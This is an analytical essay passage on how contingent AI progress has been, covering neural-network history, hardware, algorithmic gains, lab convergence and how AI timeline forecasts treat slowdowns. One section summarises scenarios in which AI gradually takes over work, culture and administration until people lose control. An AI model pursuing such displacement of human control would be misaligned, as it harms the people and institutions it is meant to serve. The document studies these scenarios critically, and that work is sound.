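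A chart of AI progress against time doesn't show the spending behind it, just as a chart of chip density doesn't show the researchers. Anyone who extends the AI chart assumes that boards, lenders and governments will go on approving much larger budgets. Competition makes that assumption reasonable for a year or two, because a company that cut its spending alone would expect to fall behind. The assumption is riskier over ten years, because AI investment depends on a few companies that watch each other closely and could all cut back together. Telephone companies were in a similar position in the late 1990s, when they raced to lay optical fibre. After 2000 their investors lost confidence at about the same time, and spending fell steeply.

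Deliberate slowdowns are harder to see in these trends than a collapse in spending would be. If time horizons double every four months, a six-week pause like the one Anthropic announced in 2026 would leave them about a fifth shorter than they would otherwise have been, even if every company joined. METR's correction in March changed some of its figures by as much. If the whole industry stopped for two years, time horizons would be 1/64 as long as the trend implied, a gap that would be obvious without a statistical model.

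## How far the history of AI could have gone otherwise

The AI models in these trends are all neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Most American researchers and funders gave up on neural networks around 1970 and did not come back until the 1980s. As with the electric lamp, an interruption like this may have changed when a technology succeeded, or what form it took, without changing whether it appeared.

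### The perceptron dispute

In the late 1950s, with money from the United States Office of Naval Research, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns into classes. His rivals worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. Two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn certain simple tasks.

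The best-known of these tasks is to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. The perceptron adds up the weights, w₁ and w₂, of whichever inputs are on, and answers yes if the sum is greater than a threshold θ. It must answer no when both inputs are off and the sum is 0, so θ can't be negative. It must answer yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then

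w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ

and it wrongly answers yes when both are on. A second layer of connections solves the problem, but Rosenblatt had no reliable way to train one.

Many people took Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points out that this did not follow, because the book's proofs covered only single-layer networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block made the same objection in 1970, with little effect. By then symbolic researchers had the backing of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and far better access to digital computers.

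Rosenblatt had also failed to attract large-scale funding well before the book came out in 1969, and two other American groups had already left the field. Marvin Denicoff, who worked on funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the usual story, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, grew out of symbolic AI's success and helped to justify that success.

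Money and alliances therefore did much to decide the dispute, but they probably had less influence on when neural networks would succeed. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. A rough calculation supports him. AlexNet, the network that won over the field in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s could do about 3 million a second, so it would have needed about 5,000 years. The fastest of 1985 would have needed about eight years. The first supercomputer that could have finished in about a week, a machine built to simulate nuclear weapons, did not exist until 1997.

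Research also continued outside the United States. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan worked on neural networks through the 1970s, and in Kyiv Alexey Ivakhnenko had trained networks with as many as eight layers by 1971. Americans returned to the subject in the 1980s and still needed more than twenty years to beat other methods at recognising ordinary photographs. If Rosenblatt had won, the small networks that banks began using in the 1990s to read handwritten digits might have come a decade earlier, but AlexNet could hardly have come much earlier without faster computers.

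### Chips built for games

The faster computers came from the video game industry. Graphics chips carry out many similar steps at once, because the pixels on a screen all need similar arithmetic. Training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can also be split into many small, similar steps. An ordinary processor handles only a few instructions at a time and fetches its numbers from memory through a narrow channel. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

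In the 2000s researchers began to use graphics chips for neural networks, which greatly reduced the hardware they needed. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. According to Hooker, another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker calls the period before this "the lost decades", because most of the necessary algorithms had existed since the 1980s. Engineers built parallel computers for AI at that time, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them, and the maker of the best-known one went bankrupt. Programming languages also favoured symbolic AI. Most AI students learned Lisp or Prolog, which were good for logic but awkward for neural networks.

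Video games probably made deep learning arrive earlier, although the hardware lottery is usually used to explain delays. Players paid for decades of work on parallel chips that AI researchers could never have financed. Without them, deep learning would have been delayed until ordinary processors were cheap enough or somebody paid for special ones. Google's use of 16,000 cores suggests that a rich company could have made deep learning work without gaming chips by the early 2010s, so the extra delay might have been several years, but probably not decades.

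Hardware may influence what form AI takes more than when it arrives. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that everyone used for neural networks. A new chip takes two or three years and 30 to 80 million dollars to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if chips best suit the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers may likewise neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it. This is the feedback in Arthur's model of competing technologies, with chip designers as the buyers.

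Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence chip design as well as adapt to it, for instance by writing algorithms for chips not yet widely available. Winning the lottery once also does not guarantee winning it again, since symbolic AI had the better tools for about thirty years and still lost its lead.

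### The result of 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network, at the University of Toronto. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures using two graphics cards made for games, and entered it in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. Each entry had five guesses per picture, and AlexNet's missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. Most researchers in the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

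Other groups were close behind AlexNet, or in some respects ahead of it. A Swiss group that included Dan Cireşan had trained deep networks on graphics chips and won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. Without AlexNet, the switch to deep networks would probably have come a year or two later. The pictures used to train AlexNet may have been harder to replace than the network. They came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had spent years assembling when many researchers thought better algorithms mattered more than larger datasets.

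If a team other than Toronto's had succeeded first, in 2013 or 2014, the methods would have been much the same, but different companies might have built the technology. Google hired all three members of the Toronto team in 2013, and one of them, Sutskever, left in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

### Backpropagation and the wait for GPT-4

The method Rosenblatt lacked, backpropagation, starts from the error in a network's answer and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and counts reinventions in 1976 and 1988. The list could be longer, since Paul Werbos proposed the method for neural networks in 1974, and Yann LeCun, David Parker, and a group including David Rumelhart and Hinton published versions in 1985 or 1986.

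These inventors had less in common than Bell and Gray. The 1976 version, by the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa, was about how rounding errors build up in a calculation and had nothing to do with neural networks. Backpropagation is an efficient use of the chain rule, which students learn in their first calculus course, so anyone who wants to adjust thousands of numbers to reduce one error is likely to find it. Backpropagation would almost certainly exist without any one of these people. But Werbos's proposal attracted little attention for a decade, so the date of a method's discovery is a poor guide to when people will use it. We also can't infer from the repeated discovery of one method how many good methods nobody has found, for the same reason that we couldn't infer it from Merton's list.

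Barnett and colleagues make a stronger claim about timing, that there was a two-year wait for GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the wait began around 2020, which is plausible. In a table of models, Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's best chip of 2020 could do roughly 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so some 27,000 of them could have trained GPT-4 in three months. At about 10,000 dollars each, the chips would have cost 270 million dollars, or 4 per cent of Nvidia's sales to data centres that year.

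But the supply of those chips in 2020 itself depended on deep learning. Nvidia's sales to data centres had grown about twentyfold in five years, in large part because companies wanted to train and run neural networks after AlexNet. If the switch to deep learning had come five years later, the computing power for GPT-4 would probably have come later too. Barnett and colleagues' two-year figure is the time one company took to use chips that the industry had already decided to buy.

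### Reasoning models and turnover at the frontier

The clearest recent case of convergence is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a capable one, R1, four months later. By the end of March 2025, xAI, Anthropic and Google had also released theirs.

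OpenAI kept many details of its method secret, so its rivals had to work out much of it for themselves. But they knew the approach worked, which is often the most valuable thing to know about an experiment. Several of them also had most of the ingredients, since Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. Without OpenAI, reasoning models would probably still have appeared, but we can't infer how much later from the six months between the first company and the fifth.

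The lead in general ability also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index for about a year, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

These figures give a rough idea of how replaceable each model was. If OpenAI had never released GPT-4, people would have waited about a year for something better, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. For a typical leading model since then, the wait would have been seven weeks. This assumes that the next model would have arrived on the same date, which is doubtful when both come from the same company. For example, OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, each of which had the highest score when it came out in early 2026.

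The count of 17 is also inexact, because Epoch AI says it recalculates every score when it adds new results. In one version of its table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1, below GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out two weeks earlier and scores 155.9. In another version, Gemini scores 156.6 and takes the lead. Such small differences don't change the general picture that several companies are close together.

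Companies that publish their models for anyone to download are not far behind either. Since January 2026 the best of these open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

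### Laboratories that share nearly everything

These companies reached similar results, but not independently, so their agreement is not strong evidence that AI's course is fixed. They read the same papers and buy many of the same chips. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Google and Amazon have invested in it while developing their own models. The laboratories influence one another, like listeners in a single world of the music experiment, and we have no second world to compare them with.

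Statisticians have a formula for how much information related results contain. If n results all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Five laboratories with a correlation of 0.8 would count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI laboratories, so the 0.8 is only an illustration, but it shows how little five similar companies may add to one.

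AI companies have also shared a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in a training budget on larger models and relatively little on more data. Over the next two years several companies trained models with 175 to 530 billion adjustable numbers, all on roughly 300 billion words or parts of words. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow together. Its model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on nearly five times as much data, beat much larger models. An observer in 2021 could have concluded from the companies' agreement that enormous models trained on relatively little data were the only efficient solution.

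Copying also makes the lag of open models hard to interpret. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If followers depend on distillation, they would slow down if the leaders did. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Chinese companies have therefore shown that they can follow closely, but not yet how fast they would progress without American models ahead of them.

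Backpropagation and the networks of the 1970s are better evidence of convergence than today's laboratories, because the people who developed them worked in different countries and fields, often without knowing of each other. They support the claim that people would have developed neural networks that learn in several layers, but provide much less support for the claim that those networks had to become chatbots built on Transformers.

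### A few inventions or many improvements

A trend made of thousands of small improvements is harder to disturb than one that rests on two or three ideas, so it matters how far AI's progress depended on particular inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated where the gains in efficiency came from. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

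Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without individual improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested made models about eight times as efficient at small scales, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 22.

Two changes turned out to matter more as models grew. One was the switch to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. The other was DeepMind's correction of Kaplan's advice. Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the budgets of 2023 and estimated these gains:

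| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72 per cent |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16 per cent |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12 per cent |

The gains multiply to about 3,400, though Ho's total is about 6.5 times larger. Because the gains multiply, each invention's share is calculated using logarithms, and two inventions account for 88 per cent of the total on that measure.

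Without the Transformer, AI progress would probably have been delayed by less than four years, and the field might have adopted a different standard design. An LSTM trained with a 2023 budget would have done only as well as a Transformer with 1/352 of that budget. Since budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, a field that kept using LSTMs would have been roughly four years behind, and falling further behind each year. But researchers could have moved to other designs. Attention, the Transformer's main component, had been in use since 2014, and several groups were looking for networks that could process a whole passage at once. State-space models, a later design that can read text in order as an LSTM does, have matched Transformers of similar size on some tests.

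These estimates depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, as Epoch AI points out, but the conclusions concern models trained with about 100,000 times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the estimated difference in scaling by 25 per cent, the two inventions still accounted for most of the gain. But the researchers could not rule out that someone with enough patience would find better settings for large LSTMs, which hardly anyone has tried to improve since 2017.

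Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better data and better model designs. They trained small models that combined published designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' results better than it first appears, because the comparison leaves out both of the large inventions. Patel and Han's oldest design was already a Transformer, and they chose the best balance of size and data for every model. The remaining gains came from a number of modest design improvements and, to a larger extent, from filtering web pages more carefully.

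Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, and that many design changes were valuable because they stopped large training runs from failing. If their result holds at larger scales, much of the progress since 2019 came from work that required funding but that many teams could have done, and no single person's idea was essential to it.

Progress that comes from scale would be easier to interrupt. Suppose that an invention's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. An observer may then credit new ideas for a gain that came from using more compute with the same invention. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger modern models becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but does not improve at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. If much of the measured progress in algorithms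 depends on scale in this way, a shortage of electricity, a loss of investors or a legal limit on compute would slow that progress as well as the growth of the models.

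## What AI forecasts assume about human decisions

Investors could stop paying for larger AI models, and governments could limit the computing power that companies use to train them. Anyone who forecasts AI has to assume something about these decisions. AI progress has had no long pause in the last ten years, so extending the trend from those years means assuming there won't be one. The trend also includes ordinary delays, such as the months that companies spent testing finished models, so it doesn't show how fast AI would advance without them.

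The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to answer that question. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company automates its programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year. In August 2026 the group announced that its forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Until then, readers could not be sure whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

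The group's simplest model uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is u today, the doubling time is D, and full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of U, then the wait is

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20. Reaching U would then take about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so a company would prefer losing all its human programmers to losing its AI in about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the upper end of what METR found in an experiment, the date is May 2029. The formula includes no human decisions, but D will stay constant only if companies keep buying chips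 and running experiments on a growing scale.

In November the group moved its forecast to an earlier date, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI itself now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather use it without human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

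This is a big change to base on one report. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because competitors could have used it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

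The group's August forecast assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Its November forecast makes a slightly different assumption, that there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If investors panicked and stopped funding data centres, AI would advance more slowly than is technically feasible, but nobody would have slowed it deliberately. Read literally, only the November forecast includes the risk of such a crash.

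Expert panels usually ask for a date without setting any such condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying each of these by the 80 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

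Two experts may both predict AGI in 2050, one because they think it is very difficult to build, and the other because they think it is fairly easy but expect governments to block it for twenty years. The median forecast combines these opinions about difficulty and government action. The same problem affects Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In July 2026, its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second milestone is harder partly because the system must also be able to assemble a model car.

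| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Assumption about slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Each forecaster decides |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | Each forecaster decides |
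| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Each forecaster decides |

Different milestones probably explain much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts, since an AI system that is excellent at AI research might still be poor at legal work. Different expectations about regulation may also explain some of the gap, but the published medians don't show how much.

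### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. By August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's.

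The forecasters also revised their own timelines, which got longer during 2025 and then shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. They made these changes because of new evidence about AI and better models of it, not because of a new law or treaty. Uncertainty about the technology alone can evidently shift a careful forecast by more than a year.

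Several of the scenario's misses concerned what people would do. In the scenario, the leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. The group says its largest error was about how much AI would matter to the public, though it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports a similar miss among eight predictions from a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. Three were on track and four were still undecided. The only clear failure was the prediction that open models would fade, which depends largely on whether companies choose to publish them.

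Surveys that asked people to forecast benchmark scores did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right for two tests, one in mathematics and one in AI research, and fairly close for two more. But it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. One likely reason is that many respondents wrongly expected AI companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

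These cases suggest that decisions are harder to forecast than test scores, but the cases are few, and the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts.

Forecasting panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the spring 2026 survey, experts, superforecasters and the public predicted the longest task, in human working time, that any AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, exceeding the public's median forecast less than three weeks after it was made.

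Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads promised in six months took six to 18 months. Some forecasters who expected slower progress may have allowed for regulation or a crash that didn't happen, which could explain errors in ten-year forecasts but hardly in three-week ones.

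A forecast can also predict benchmark results correctly but misjudge how well AI does real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Real research rarely has goals as clear as those of METR's tasks. Naam does not have comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, so both findings could be correct.

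### Combining two futures

Suppose that an AI milestone has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 25 per cent chance with one. These numbers are invented. If s is the chance of a slowdown, the overall chance is

0.60 × (1 − s) + 0.25 × s = 0.60 − 0.35s

A forecaster who assumes a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown arrives at a forecast of 53 per cent, while one who assumes a 50 per cent chance arrives at 42.5 per cent. Their published figures can differ by more than ten points even if they agree completely about the technology.

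Policy affects a forecast most when a slowdown would greatly change the chance that the technology arrives by the deadline. For a deadline next month, that chance might be 2 per cent without a slowdown and 1 per cent with one. For a deadline in 2100, it might be 95 per cent without and 90 per cent with. In both cases, the likelihood of a slowdown hardly changes the forecast. It matters much more for deadlines in between, when the technology might be ready but a slowdown could delay it past the date.

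The length of the slowdown also matters. If the chance that the milestone has arrived rises by 15 percentage points a year around 2028, a six-week pause lowers that chance by less than 2 points and a two-year pause lowers it by about 30. If someone gives the milestone only a 5 per cent chance without a slowdown, even a complete ban can't lower their forecast by more than 5 points, so they would learn more by studying the technology than by studying what Congress might do.

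A further difficulty is that slowdowns are more likely when AI is advancing quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 because its models had become capable enough to break into other people's systems. Suppose that AI turns out to be either easy or hard to improve, with equal probability:

| | Easy to improve | Hard to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 60% | 10% |
| Milestone by 2028 without a slowdown | 90% | 20% |
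| Milestone by 2028 with a slowdown | 40% | 10% |

A slowdown lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by 50 percentage points in one column and 10 in the other. Yet across all futures, the milestone would occur in about 42 per cent of those without a slowdown and about 36 per cent of those with one, a difference of only 6 points. This comparison understates the effect because most of the futures without a slowdown are ones in which AI was hard to improve, so nobody felt a need to slow it.

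"If there is no slowdown" can therefore mean two things. If we learn that no slowdown happened, the chance is 42 per cent. If we suppose that nobody would slow down however fast AI advanced, the chance is the average of 90 and 20 per cent, which is 55 per cent. The AI Futures Project's condition is closer to the second meaning.

Panels could collect the numbers for such a calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey with questions about several risks under different scenarios of AI progress and, separately, about the chance that a major government would restrict the release of a model. To forecast a date for AGI this way, the panel would also have to estimate how much each kind of restriction would delay it.

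### Scenarios in which nobody resists

A scenario describes how events might follow from one another rather than giving a probability, so it can include strikes, elections and wars. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that many AI scenarios leave these out. He mainly criticizes two 2025 papers, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose control to AI gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. In Kulveit's version, AI replaces workers, fills culture with its own products and takes over administration, until institutions no longer serve people.

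Jedlička objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence would be likely to organise, as the Luddites did in 1811 and Hollywood writers did in 2023. Their reactions would also vary by country. The European Union has stronger job protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict both a technology and public discussion of it. Some people would become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others would resent being told what to do by a machine.

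History gives this argument some support. The Luddites failed, but the farm workers who smashed English threshing machines in 1830 had more success. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites on both movements, concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. The Hollywood writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. These examples show that resistance is likely and sometimes changes how people use a technology, but not that it can stop the technology's development elsewhere.

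Jedlička describes a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. They might ban advanced AI, for instance, or start a war to prevent a rival from building it. He gives no probability or date for this and says that such upheavals are hard to foresee. He also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. So his argument is a good reason to consider more scenarios, but forecasters can't use it to judge whether AI will arrive sooner or later.

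He is less critical of *AI 2027*, because it includes a conflict between America and China. One could also defend the scenario on the grounds that a year or two leaves little time for a mass movement to form. That is reasonable for strikes and elections, which take time to organise, but a company or a president can order a pause in a day.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the change AI brings will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the idea that AI will determine its own future. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, which requires people to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around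 a central steam engine. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to be slow, since mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence.

On this view, a model's exam results are little help in predicting when it will replace doctors or lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of important decisions and to spend more of their working time supervising AI. This is partly a prediction and partly advice. The prediction could fail if employers found supervision expensive and dropped it.

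People who expect fast change usually reply that AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals. A company can use its own model for research as soon as training ends, without a regulator's approval or a new building. If that makes the next model much better, AI could become extremely capable while most of the economy works as it did before. METR's finding at Anthropic is the best evidence for this reply, and Naam's figures from OpenAI are evidence against it. Even if the reply is right, a superhuman researcher would still need chips, and chipmakers would need time to build factories.

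The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Adoption across the economy depends on millions of managers, customers and officials, who are unlikely to change their minds all at once, while frontier research depends on the executives of a few companies and the governments that could stop them. Forecasters may be able to predict roughly how many firms will use AI in 2030 without knowing whether three companies will agree to stop training larger models.

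### Forecasts that change what they predict

Jedlička also discusses reflexive forecasts, which alter the behaviour they predict. His example comes from Merton, who made the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

A warning can start a race in much the same way. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Technology and Society calls it the mother of all warnings about an emerging technology and credits it with leading to the Manhattan Project. The letter probably gets too much credit, because the government at first provided only $6,000, and a British report in 1941 did more to persuade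 it that a bomb was practical. But fear of a German bomb did drive the project, and the forecast behind that fear turned out to be wrong, because Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

AI companies might race for the same reason. In the earlier example of two companies whose uncontrolled AI would also harm its maker, each did better to slow down only if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to slow down. A forecaster they both trusted would give them a reason to race by putting that chance at 30 per cent, and a reason to slow down by putting it at 70 per cent. Either forecast would make the outcome it predicted more likely, and evidence about chips or algorithms could not show beforehand which was right.

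Warnings can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst of the damage never happened. Scientists could still tell that the warning was right, because they could measure the gases in the upper atmosphere and test the chemistry separately.

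Kokotajlo hopes for something similar. The AI Futures Project published a plan for avoiding what it had predicted in July 2026 and proposals for regulation in August, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. If he persuades the government to slow AI down, there may be no superhuman researcher in 2027. Because the forecast assumed no slowdown, that outcome would not show whether it was right. Forecasters could reduce this problem by also making predictions that can be checked sooner, such as how much AI will speed up programming in the next six months.

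A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Take the milestone with a chance of 0.60 − 0.35s, and suppose that the chance of a slowdown, s, always equals whatever probability p the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, the true chance falls to 39 per cent. An announcement stays accurate only if

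p = 0.60 − 0.35p

which gives p = 0.60/1.35, or 44 per cent. A forecaster who announces that figure will still be right after everyone has heard it. In practice nobody knows how governments respond to forecasts well enough to do this calculation, but it shows that a reaction doesn't always make prediction impossible.

### Easier to describe, harder to forecast

AI could make other forecasts more reflexive too. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes how researchers use language models to map a culture. The models represent words, images or scientific papers as points in a space, with similar items close together. These maps can have predictive value. In one study, GPT-3, trained on text written before the COVID-19 pandemic, predicted the arguments that Republicans and Democrats would later make about vaccine mandates.

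But the same models now write messages, recommend videos and advise campaigns. When a pollster finds a new group of like-minded voters, for example, politicians can write messages aimed at them, which may change what those voters think. Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that as AI describes a culture more precisely, it becomes worse at predicting how that culture will change. They playfully call this an uncertainty principle, after Werner Heisenberg's rule that nobody can know both a particle's position and its momentum exactly.

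Heisenberg's rule sets a numerical limit, but nobody has measured the size of the tendency they describe. The opposite could also happen if millions of people ask the same few models for advice, because their opinions may become more alike and easier to predict. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people use AI to persuade others to change or to get a conventional answer.

Guilbeault and colleagues also claim that no company's caution could have kept these tools purely descriptive. Within about a year of publishing its Transformer design, Google had used it to build BERT, which mainly analyses text, and OpenAI had used it to build GPT, which writes text. So once Google had published the design, it could not prevent text generators by declining to build one. But the example leaves open what would have happened if Google had kept the design secret, or if every company had been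 cautious.

### Choosing a method for each question

Trend methods are best for totals that depend on many separate decisions, over periods shorter than the historical record they draw on. Examples include the price of computing power in three years and the number of firms using AI in two years. Trend methods also work for benchmark scores a year ahead, unless the best models are already close to full marks. The forecaster should base the margin of error on how far similar forecasts have missed, and say what spending the trend requires.

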